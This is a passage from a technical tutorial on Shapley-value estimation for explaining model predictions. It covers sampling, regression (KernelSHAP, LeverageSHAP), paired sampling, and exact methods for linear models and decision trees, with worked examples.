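A different formula for the same average comes from Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension of 1972. Let every feature except i join a coalition independently with probability q, and let eᵢ(q) be the expected marginal contribution of feature i to that coalition. Then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

This holds because giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1 produces a random ordering. If feature i arrives at time q, each other feature has already arrived with probability q, so averaging over q is the same as averaging over orderings. In the three-feature game, feature 2 contributes 2 when feature 3 is present and 0 otherwise, so e₂(q) = 2q and the integral is 1.

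Okhrati and Lipani turned this formula into an estimator in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020). The estimator steps q through the grid 0, 1/Q, 2/Q, …, 1, draws two coalitions at each point, and records every feature's marginal contribution to each. They tested it on a neural network with 15 credit-card features, for which they could compute exact values. With 2,000 samples, the mean squared error was 43% lower than with permutation sampling, and 78% lower when they also used each coalition's complement. This is probably because the grid covers small and large coalitions evenly, while random orderings leave each feature's position to chance.

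Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) pointed out in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* that the grid also introduces bias. Okhrati and Lipani's algorithm sums over Q + 1 grid points but divides by Q, so its expected estimate for feature 2 is 1 + 1/Q instead of 1. The bias is negligible at Q = 1,000 but is 10% at Q = 10. Drawing q uniformly at random removes it. Drawing one random q from each of Q equal segments also removes it and keeps the grid's even coverage.

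Better numerical integration can also reduce the grid error. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Simpson's rule, which is exact for polynomials up to degree 3. An interaction of order k makes eᵢ(q) a polynomial of degree k − 1, so the grid causes no error if no interaction exceeds order 4. Only one coalition is possible at q = 0 and at q = 1, so they compute those points exactly and use the sampling budget for the points between them. Their experiments measured each feature's effect on a model's overall performance, so the results don't show how well the method explains single predictions.

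The contributions from a multilinear sample need not add up to the prediction difference, as those from one ordering do. In the three-feature game, drawing the empty coalition gives (1, 0, 0), which sums to 1, and drawing {2, 3} gives (1, 2, 2), which sums to 5. The usual correction divides the gap equally among the features. The true values lie on the plane of vectors with the right total, and the correction moves the estimate to the nearest point on that plane, so it never increases the Euclidean distance to the true values. The same correction works for IME.

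### Using every value for every feature

In permutation sampling, each coalition value helps to estimate at most two Shapley values, as Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, note. Yet v(S) appears in the formula for all d of them, with a plus sign for the members of S and a minus sign for the other features. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) takes advantage of this. It draws m coalitions S₁, …, S_m and estimates

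$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v(S_j)\,\frac{p_{|S_j|-1}\,\mathbf{1}[i\in S_j]-p_{|S_j|}\,\mathbf{1}[i\notin S_j]}{P(S_j)}$$

Here p_s = s!(d − s − 1)!/d! is the weight from the Shapley formula, P(S) is the probability of drawing S, and **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by P(S) corrects for drawing some coalitions more often than others, so the estimate is unbiased.

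The drawback of MSR is its variance, which depends on the squared coalition values, v(S)² (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). The variance of estimators that sample marginal contributions depends instead on the squared differences [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]², which are usually much smaller.

Suppose we apply MSR to the three-feature game by picking a coalition size from 0 to 3 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. For feature 2, each term of the sum has a standard deviation of 2.5, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 630 draws. Adding 100 to every coalition value changes no marginal contribution, so permutation sampling gives the same estimates and still needs 100 orderings. But drawing {2} now adds a term of 400 to the MSR sum, and drawing {1, 3} adds −404. The standard deviation rises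 to 223, and the same standard error takes about five million draws.

Subtracting v(∅) from every value removes a constant like this one but not the variation between coalitions, which can still be large when the prediction is far from v(∅). Witter and colleagues therefore subtract a fitted proxy model of the whole game.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) proposed SVARM, another way to reuse values, in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*. SVARM treats φᵢ as an average over coalitions that contain feature i minus an average over coalitions that don't. It alternates between sampling a coalition to update the "with" average of each member and sampling one to update the "without" average of each absent feature. Larger coalitions update more "with" averages, so SVARM draws size s with probability proportional to 1/s for those updates and 1/(n − s) for the "without"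 updates, where n is the number of features. Adding a constant to every coalition's value shifts both averages equally, so their difference doesn't change.

Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that SVARM is unbiased and that its variance is at most

$$\frac{2H_d}{m-2d}\,\bigl(\sigma_i^{+2}+\sigma_i^{-2}\bigr),\qquad H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the coalition values with and without feature i. H_d is only about 5.2 for a hundred features, whereas the corresponding bound for permutation sampling grows in proportion to d. But the two bounds involve different variances. If v(S) = |S|, every feature always contributes exactly 1, so a single ordering gives the exact answer. The coalition values still range from 0 to d, and SVARM's estimates remain noisy.

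Stratified SVARM handles this case by keeping a separate average for each coalition size. Coalitions of the same size usually have more similar values, and in this example they are identical. Stratification also lets each sampled coalition update all d estimates. The method evaluates the coalitions of sizes 0, 1, d − 1 and d exactly, since there are only 2d + 2 of them, and samples the rest. In tests on 14-word film reviews, images divided into 14 regions and income data with 14 features, a version that never drew the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP.

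### Dividing the budget unevenly

Stratification can also improve estimators that sample marginal contributions. In the three-feature game, feature 2 always contributes 0 when it joins first and 2 when it joins last, so only its contribution in the middle position varies. With 99 random draws, the standard error is 0.10. Dividing the draws equally among the three positions reduces it to 0.058, and using one draw each for the first and last positions and 97 for the middle reduces it to 0.034.

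In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues allocate samples among strata to minimize the variance of the estimate. They report gains from stratification of around 30% on average. In practice, the variance within each stratum isn't known in advance, so an estimator must use some of its samples to estimate it.

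Variance can differ even more between features than between positions. One of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's datasets, on heart arrhythmia, has 279 features. The largest variance for any feature value was 0.03, but the average over all features was no more than about 0.001 for any model. Giving every feature as many draws as the most variable one needs would therefore take about 30 times as many draws as setting each feature's number of draws according to its own variance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggested the second approach in their 2010 paper, and Chen and colleagues credit the adaptive version of IME to the pair's 2014 follow-up, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*.

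Chen and colleagues tested the idea by adding 100 features with no effect on the model to a diabetes dataset with ten features. The extra features slowed convergence, but they slowed the adaptive methods least, probably because those methods could stop sampling features whose contributions did not vary. Permutation sampling cannot skip features this way because every ordering includes every feature. A user must therefore choose between reusing coalition values and concentrating samples on the features whose contributions vary most.

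Adaptive allocation can also stop too early. If it takes five initial draws for feature 2 of the three-feature game, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the method could return 0 or 2 when the true value is 1.

### Ignoring distant features

Some methods that need only the model's outputs, such as L-Shapley and C-Shapley, can have a bias that no amount of sampling removes. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) designed these two for text and images, where the features most likely to interact are close together.

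L-Shapley of order k computes an exact Shapley value for each feature in a smaller game that includes only features within k steps of it and treats all others as absent. For text with k = 2, each word's game has at most five words. Overlapping games share evaluations, so the method needs 16 evaluations per word, or 1,600 for a 100-word text instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

The bias comes from interactions that reach beyond the neighbourhood. If the features of the three-feature game are in the order 2, 1, 3 and k = 1, features 2 and 3 are two steps apart, so L-Shapley never includes one when it scores the other. It returns (1, 0, 0) on every run, although the true values are (1, 1, 1). The same can happen with text, as in the film review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", where "not" also reverses "entertaining" but is three words away from it, outside its neighbourhood at k = 2.

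C-Shapley reduces the computation further by considering only unbroken runs of words. When it scores "not" in the review above, for example, it skips the fragment "It not heartwarming", which rarely occurs in real text. For k = 2, nine runs contain a given word in the middle of a long text, and the marginal contribution to a run of u words has a weight of 2/(u(u + 1)(u + 2)). These weights add up to 0.64, so a word that always contributes exactly 1 gets a score of 0.64. C-Shapley scores are therefore better suited to ranking words than to dividing up a prediction.

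Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε if the feature's dependence on distant features, given the nearby ones, is at most ε. This limit on dependence must hold whether or not the model's output is known. The theorem assumes coalition values that condition on the present features. In their experiments, they instead replaced absent words with padding, so the guarantee does not directly cover those results.

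Raising k lets L-Shapley capture longer interactions, but each increase of 1 quadruples the number of model evaluations. At k = 5, a 100-word text takes about 102,000 evaluations. Permutation sampling, which doesn't have this bias, could use the same number of evaluations to sample about a thousand orderings.

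## How do KernelSHAP and other regression estimators work?

Regression estimators fit a sum of feature effects to the sampled coalition values and return its coefficients. Like maximum sample reuse, they use each coalition value for every feature, but most of their variance comes from how far the game departs from such a sum, not from the size of the coalition values.

### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

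In an additive game, each feature i has a fixed coefficient βᵢ, and a coalition's value is v(∅) plus the coefficients of its members. Charnes, Golany and colleagues proved in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form* (1988) that the Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive game that best fits v by weighted least squares:

$$\phi=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

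subject to the coefficients adding up to v(D) − v(∅), as the efficiency axiom requires. Many papers multiply the weights by d − 1, which doesn't change the solution.

In the three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, all six coalitions in the sum have the same weight, 1/6. The Shapley values (1, 1, 1) leave these residuals:

| Coalition S | v(S) | Sum of coefficients | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
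| {2} | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| {3} | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Because the total is fixed, the fit can change only by moving credit from one feature to another. No such move reduces the squared error if every feature has the same sum of weighted residuals over the coalitions that contain it. Here the unweighted residuals sum to −2 for each feature, so (1, 1, 1) is the best fit.

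The general proof uses the same condition. For some constant c, the coalitions containing any two given features have a total weight of c, and those containing any one given feature have a total weight of c + 1/d. Substituting these totals into the condition gives

$$\beta_i = d\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq D} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every feature. In the Shapley formula, a coalition of size s has weight p_{s−1} for its members and −p_s for the other features, with p_s = s!(d − s − 1)!/d! as before. Adding p_s·v(S) for every coalition except D raises all the Shapley values equally and leaves only members with a weight, p_{s−1} + p_s. That sum equals d·w(S), so the two formulas agree up to a constant, and the required total fixes the constant.

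### The KernelSHAP algorithm

KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions:

1. Compute v(∅) and v(D).
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), then draw a random coalition of that size. Repeat this n times.
3. Compute the value of each sampled coalition.
4. Find the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the sample, subject to the required total.

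Step 2 draws each coalition with probability proportional to w(S), so step 4 needs no weights. If a method draws coalitions with some other probability P(S), it weights each squared error by w(S)/P(S).

Write z for a coalition as a vector of zeros and ones, and **1** for a vector of ones. Let Â be the sample average of zzᵀ and b̂ the sample average of z[v(z) − v(∅)]. Covert and Lee give the solution of step 4 as

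$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(D)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

If the game is additive, the regression estimate is exact once the sample determines all the coefficients, which takes at least d − 1 coalitions. Otherwise, interactions act as noise around the additive fit. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation, its library, which wraps the SHAP package, samples 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default, or 2,248 for a hundred features.

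### Bias and the unbiased variant

The averages Â and b̂ are each unbiased, but the formula multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and both come from the same sample, so the expected result may not equal the Shapley values. For this reason, Covert and Lee could not prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich showed in *Shapley Values* that it cannot be unbiased, because some samples do not determine a unique solution, so the estimator has no well-defined expected value.

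This matters little in practice. In the three-feature game, a sample fails to determine the coefficients only if every draw is either one particular coalition or its complement. This happens a third of the time with two draws, but only about once in 20,000 samples with ten. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that the error approaches a normal distribution with variance proportional to 1/n, as Covert and Lee had conjectured.

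Covert and Lee's unbiased variant replaces Â with its exact expected value, A, which depends only on the sampling probabilities. For three features, A has entries of 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. Only b̂ is then random. The solution is linear in b̂, so its expected value is exactly φ. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this variant is equivalent to maximum sample reuse.

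The unbiased variant also shares that method's high variance. Suppose that by chance feature 1 appears in more of the sampled coalitions than expected. In standard KernelSHAP, both Â and b̂ reflect the excess, so the regression corrects for it. The unbiased variant replaces Â with the exact matrix A, which doesn't reflect the excess, so its estimates are noisy even in an additive game.

Covert and Lee compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error. They explained 100 predictions on each of four datasets, and the table gives the number of samples relative to the fastest version.

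| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired sampling | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without pairing, the unbiased variant needed between 24 and about 1,300 times as many samples as KernelSHAP. Across 250 repeated explanations of one census prediction, nearly all of KernelSHAP's error was variance, so removing its bias would have barely reduced the error.

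Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) explain the gap with error bounds in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. The bound for the unbiased variant depends on the coalition values themselves, whereas the bound for regression depends only on the residuals of the additive fit. They also improve the unbiased variant by subtracting an equal share of v(D) − v(∅) for each present feature before estimating b. In their tests, regression was still generally more accurate for the same number of samples. Regression takes longer to solve because its running time grows with d² rather than d. The difference matters for a fast model with thousands of features, but otherwise running the model usually takes most of the time.

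### The lasso option in the SHAP library

The SHAP library can use a lasso to choose which features KernelSHAP gives nonzero values. This suits models that use few of their features. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on the method, penalized regression was much more accurate than averaging over orderings for a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features.

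For other models, the option adds a bias that sampling more coalitions may not remove. In an additive game where each of 20 features contributes exactly 1, ordinary KernelSHAP returns 1 for every feature once it has 19 linearly independent coalitions. If it keeps only ten features and preserves the total, those ten get an average of 2 and the other ten get 0, however many coalitions it samples.

The `l1_reg` argument controls this option. According to Seldon's documentation, it can choose the penalty with a statistical criterion such as AIC, keep a fixed number of features, or turn the penalty off. The default is easy to overlook and may differ between versions. A tutorial for Contextual AI, another library that wraps SHAP, shows an old release's warning that the "auto" setting would change from using AIC in some cases to keeping ten features. A user who wants Shapley values for every feature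 should therefore set `l1_reg=False` explicitly. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues turned the penalty off in their benchmark, so results obtained with the penalty on are not directly comparable with theirs.

### LeverageSHAP: choosing more informative coalitions

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which is intuitive but not necessarily best. With a hundred features, about 20% of the coalitions it draws contain either 1 or 99 features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced LeverageSHAP, which instead draws coalitions according to how much each could influence the fit.

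The leverage score measures this influence. For row x of a regression matrix X, it is x(XᵀX)⁺xᵀ, where ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. A high score means few other rows provide information about the same combination of coefficients. Sampling rows by leverage is a standard way to approximate the solution to a large regression, but here the matrix has 2ᵈ − 2 rows, so computing every score directly would take too long.

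Musco and Witter found a simple formula for the scores. To remove the constraint on the total, they subtract |S|/d from each entry of z. The row for coalition S is then

$$a_S=\sqrt{w(S)}\Bigl(z-\frac{|S|}{d}\mathbf 1\Bigr)$$

For any vector whose entries sum to zero, multiplying by the matrix AᵀA built from these rows (a different A from the one above) is the same as dividing by d. The leverage score is therefore d times the squared length of the row. The squared length of z − (|S|/d)**1** is |S|(d − |S|)/d, so

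$$\ell_S=d\,w(S)\,\frac{|S|(d-|S|)}{d}=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}}$$

The scores of the $\binom{d}{|S|}$ coalitions of each size add up to 1, so LeverageSHAP can pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With a hundred features, sizes 1 and 99 together account for only about 2% of the draws.

### What the accuracy guarantees cover

Let R be the weighted squared error that remains when the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, LeverageSHAP's estimates have a weighted squared error of at most (1 + ε)R if the expected number of evaluations is

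$$m=O\Bigl(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\Bigr)$$

For fixed ε and δ, this grows in proportion to d log d. The theorem bounds how well the estimates fit the coalition values, not how close they are to the Shapley values. But when the estimates have the right total, their squared distance from the Shapley values is exactly d times the excess error in the fit. The theorem therefore implies

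$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le \varepsilon\,d\,R$$

In the three-feature game, four residuals are −1 and each has weight 1/6, so R = 2/3 and the squared error is at most 2ε. An additive game has R = 0, so the estimates are exact. If interactions dominate, the bound can be large even for small ε. Musco and Witter found that every regression method they tested became less accurate as the additive fit got worse.

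Once the second term dominates, the error bound falls at the same 1/√m rate as in ordinary sampling. By contrast, it is NP-hard to compute approximations with a guaranteed small error relative to each Shapley value.

KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved one in 2025. To keep the distance between the estimated and true Shapley values below t with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

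$$m=O\left(c\,d\left[\frac{dR}{\delta t^2}+\log\frac d\delta\right]\right)$$

evaluations, with c = 1 for LeverageSHAP and c = log d for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's bound is therefore at most a factor of log d worse. It can also be better, by up to a factor of d/log d, if the large residuals are in very small or very large coalitions, which KernelSHAP samples most often.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) examines how many samples make the higher-order terms in the error negligible. If the coalition values are bounded and the leading error term grows no faster than d, about d log⁴ d samples are enough for KernelSHAP and about d log² d for LeverageSHAP. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples than LeverageSHAP.

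Users cannot calculate from any of these bounds how many evaluations a particular explanation needs, because R depends on all 2ᵈ coalition values. In practice, leverage sampling does seem to help. In Musco and Witter's tests, LeverageSHAP's error was on average about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also found leverage sampling more accurate than kernel sampling.

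### Sampling without replacement

Independent draws can repeat a coalition, and a repeated coalition adds no information about the game. With 20 features and 2,000 draws, KernelSHAP would draw the 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19 about 590 times in total. Even with 2ᵈ draws, it would probably miss some coalitions and give an inexact answer.

The SHAP library reduces this waste by evaluating every coalition of a given size when its sampling budget is large enough. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight features. With more features, it combines exact calculations with paired sampling.

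LeverageSHAP includes each coalition and its complement at most once, with a probability based on their leverage scores. It sets these probabilities so that the expected number of evaluations equals the budget, then weights each included coalition by the inverse of its probability. Coalitions of the same size have the same probability, so the algorithm does not need to list them all. It draws how many to include from each size and then picks them at random. Musco and Witter's released code fixes these counts in advance so that it uses exactly the requested budget. They expect their guarantee to hold for this version too, but have not proved it.

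The benefit of sampling without replacement depends mainly on the share of the coalitions that the budget covers. Musco and Witter found that it reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of 1.1 to 10 for small d, with the largest gains as the budget approached 2ᵈ, but made little difference for large d. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found sampling with replacement more accurate for regression on some datasets. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposed another version of KernelSHAP that samples without replacement. It performed about as well as a version in the *shapr* package that samples with replacement.

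### Why paired sampling works

Paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition S together with its complement Sᶜ, usually helps much more. In Musco and Witter's tests with different sample sizes, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more in every setting.

To see why, split the game into an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

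The value function v(S) is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when S is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of the even part are all zero, so the Shapley values of v depend only on the odd part.

The proof matches each coalition S that contains feature i with its complement, which does not. If S has size s, its weight in the Shapley formula for feature i is p_{s−1}. The complement has size d − s and weight −p_{d−s}. Since the even part has the same value on both, together they contribute

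$$v_{\text{even}}(S)\,\bigl(p_{s-1}-p_{d-s}\bigr)$$

Both p_{s−1} and p_{d−s} equal (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d!, so the contribution is zero. Every coalition belongs to exactly one such pair, so the sum is zero. By additivity, v has the same Shapley values as its odd part.

The three-feature game splits as follows:

| S and its complement | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | Even part | Odd part at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
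| ∅ and {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The odd part is −1.5 plus 1 for each present feature, so it is additive, and its coefficients are the Shapley values (1, 1, 1). The interaction between features 2 and 3 makes the original game non-additive, but only the even part is non-additive.

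In a regression on unpaired coalitions, the even part acts as noise. For example, v({2}) = 0 alone implies β₂ = 0, while v({1, 3}) = 1 alone implies β₁ + β₃ = 1 and therefore β₂ = 2, since the coefficients must add up to 3. A regression on both coalitions averages the two answers and gets the correct value of 1. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove that pairing always separates the regression into independent fits of the odd and even parts, so the even part cannot affect the estimated Shapley values.

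If a game has no interactions above order 2, its odd part is additive. Mayer and Wüthrich show that for such a game, any d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements give exact Shapley values. Including v(∅) and v(D), this takes 2d coalition values. For thirty features, that is 60 values instead of about a billion. For games with higher-order interactions, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features.

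### Pairing orderings

Permutation sampling can use the same idea by following each ordering with its reverse, which passes through the complements of the original coalitions. In the three-feature game, the ordering 3, 1, 2 gives (1, 2, 0), and its reverse, 2, 1, 3, gives (1, 0, 2). Their average is exactly (1, 1, 1). Averaging the two orderings splits the credit for any pairwise interaction correctly, because the feature that comes second gets all of it and each feature comes second once.

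Averaging an ordering with its reverse does not give exact Shapley values for the three-way interaction x₁·x₂·x₃, with the explicand at (1, 1, 1) and absent features set to 0. The last feature in an ordering gets all the credit, so the ordering 3, 1, 2 gives (0, 1, 0) and its reverse gives (0, 0, 1). Their average is (0, 1/2, 1/2) instead of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because the middle feature never comes last and gets no credit. Pairing still halves the mean squared error, summed over the three features, from 1/3 for two independent orderings to 1/6.

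Paired orderings also have an advantage over paired KernelSHAP when only some features have complicated interactions. In a five-feature game that Mayer and Wüthrich constructed, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while the other three have higher-order interactions. One ordering and its reverse gave feature 1's exact value, −0.815. KernelSHAP with 100 sampled pairs gave −0.859, because it fits all the features together, so errors from one group can affect the estimates for the other. But in a ten-feature example, KernelSHAP was more efficient overall, with lower variance than paired orderings after adjusting for the number of evaluations.

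### When pairing can hurt

A budget of m evaluations allows either m independent coalitions or m/2 pairs, each made up of a coalition and its complement. Pairing therefore wastes up to half the budget if the complement adds little information.

Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. The middle feature in any ordering gets all the credit, and reversing the ordering leaves the same feature in the middle. Adding the reverse ordering therefore leaves the mean squared error at 2/3, whereas two independent orderings would reduce it to 1/3. In KernelSHAP, the paired coalitions {1} and {2, 3} are also redundant, because v({1}) = 0 and v({2, 3}) = 1 both imply β₁ = 0. Pairing removes no noise here because the even part of this game is constant.

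The available proofs do not show that pairing always helps for a fixed number of evaluations. Covert and Lee's result for the unbiased variant requires a condition on the game that may not hold. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's asymptotic variance, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, which gives the paired version twice as many evaluations.

Games where pairing reduces accuracy seem to be uncommon in practice. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared paired and unpaired sampling in regressions that included interaction terms, using 10,000 coalition values for each explanation. Paired sampling was more accurate on every dataset, across tabular, text and image models.

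## When can a model's structure give exact Shapley values?

Sampling and regression estimators treat the model as a black box and work from a fraction of its 2ᵈ coalition values. An algorithm that uses the model's formula can sometimes sum over all the coalitions at once. This is easiest when the model is a sum of simple parts, because additivity lets the algorithm compute Shapley values for each part separately and add them.

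### Linear models

Take the linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d·x_d and a single baseline b. Adding feature i to a coalition changes its input from bᵢ to xᵢ and leaves everything else alone. The output therefore changes by βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whichever features are already present. All of feature i's marginal contributions are equal, so their average is the same number. The marginal rule averages over K background rows, which replaces bᵢ with the background mean μᵢ:

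$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

LinearSHAP computes exact Shapley values for linear models under the baseline and marginal rules, using one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. The same approach works for any model that sums a separate function gᵢ of each feature. For these models, φᵢ is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background rows.

Under the conditional rule the formula fails when features are correlated, because adding feature i also changes the expected values of the absent features. Chen and colleagues describe a version for this case, correlated LinearSHAP, which assumes Gaussian data. The conditional Shapley values are then

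$$\phi_i=\beta^{\top}A_i\,\mu+\beta^{\top}B_i\,x$$

where the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ are sums over all coalitions but do not depend on the explicand. Correlated LinearSHAP estimates them once by sampling, and each explanation after that takes only a few matrix multiplications. The result is not exact. It has variance from the sampling, and bias if the data are not Gaussian.

### The credit from one leaf of a tree

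A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no splits and returns the value at the leaf the input reaches. Its prediction is a sum over leaves, where each contributes its value if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are additive, so an algorithm can treat each leaf as a separate game.

Interventional TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this to compute baseline and marginal Shapley values. They published the algorithm without a proof, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, later supplied. The proof starts with one leaf and one background row. For each coalition, the tree receives the explicand's values for the present features and the background row's values for the absent ones. Each split on the path to the leaf then has one of four effects:

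- If both the explicand and the background row satisfy the split, it never blocks the path.
- If neither satisfies it, no coalition reaches the leaf, and the leaf gives no credit.
- If only the explicand satisfies it, the split's feature must be present.
- If only the background row satisfies it, the split's feature must be absent.

A path can test the same feature twice. If one test requires the feature to be present and the other requires it to be absent, no coalition reaches the leaf.

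In the remaining cases, let p be the number of features that must be present, n the number that must be absent, and λ the leaf's value. The leaf contributes λ when all p features are present and all n are absent, and 0 otherwise. No other feature affects this game. Removing the other features doesn't change the Shapley values of these p + n features, because a random ordering of all the features also puts these p + n in random order.

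There are (p + n)! such orderings. One of the p features switches the leaf on only if the other p − 1 come before it and all n come after it, which happens in (p − 1)!·n! orderings. One of the n features switches the leaf off only if all p come before it and the other n − 1 come after it, which happens in p!·(n − 1)! orderings. The credits are therefore

$$\frac{(p-1)!\,n!}{(p+n)!}\,\lambda\quad\text{for each of the }p\text{ features,}\qquad -\frac{p!\,(n-1)!}{(p+n)!}\,\lambda\quad\text{for each of the }n\text{ features.}$$

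With p = 2 and n = 1, for example, the first two features get λ/6 each and the third gets −λ/3. These sum to zero, as efficiency requires, because neither the explicand nor the background row reaches this leaf, only a row that combines their feature values.

### A worked tree

Suppose a lender's decision tree predicts the probability of default. For applicants with debts above 20,000, the tree returns 0.3 if their income exceeds 50,000 and 0.6 otherwise. For all other applicants, it returns 0.1 if they are over 30 and 0.2 otherwise.

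The tree returns 0.3 for the explicand, a 25-year-old with debts of 25,000 and an income of 60,000. It returns 0.1 for the background row, a 40-year-old with debts of 10,000 and an income of 40,000.

| Leaf | Value | Must be present | Must be absent | Debts | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts, high income | 0.3 | debts, income | none | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| High debts, low income | 0.6 | debts | income | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
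| Low debts, over 30 | 0.1 | none | debts, age | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Low debts, 30 or under | 0.2 | age | debts | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| **Sum over leaves** | | | | **+0.30** | **−0.15** | **+0.05** |

The Shapley values add up to 0.20, the difference between the two predictions. The second leaf gives the largest individual credits, although neither person reaches it.

A second background row describes a 50-year-old with debts of 30,000 and an income of 40,000, for whom the tree returns 0.6. Both this person and the explicand have high debts, so only the difference in income affects the prediction, and the values for debts, income and age are (0, −0.30, 0). Averaging over the two rows gives the marginal Shapley values (0.15, −0.225, 0.025). They add up to −0.05, which is the explicand's prediction of 0.3 minus the average background prediction of 0.35.

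When an ensemble sums its trees' outputs, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the individual trees. A boosted classifier usually converts the summed output to a probability with a nonlinear function, such as the logistic function. The exact values then explain the summed output, not the probability, just as LinearSHAP explains the linear score of a logistic regression.

Apart from rounding, the result equals the marginal Shapley values for the background set, because the leaf credits account for all 2ᵈ coalitions and the average includes every background row. It has no sampling variance, so Chen and colleagues could use Interventional TreeSHAP to compute the true values against which they measured the errors of sampling estimators. The choice of background rows can still introduce error.

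### Using the whole dataset as background

Interventional TreeSHAP can skip some leaves. When the explicand and the background row take the same branch, it follows only that branch. When they take different branches on a new feature, it follows both and records whether the feature must be present or absent on each. If they split again on a recorded feature, it follows only the branch consistent with the record. Laberge and Pequignot note that the time for one tree and one background row is then at most proportional to the number of nodes.

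However, the algorithm repeats this for every pair of explicand and background row. With M explicands, K background rows, and T trees of up to L leaves and depth H, the SHAP package takes O(MKTLH) time. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that the package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background set for these calculations. Users may not notice this. If the data are sorted by date or outcome, those rows may represent the rest badly, so it is safer to shuffle the data first.

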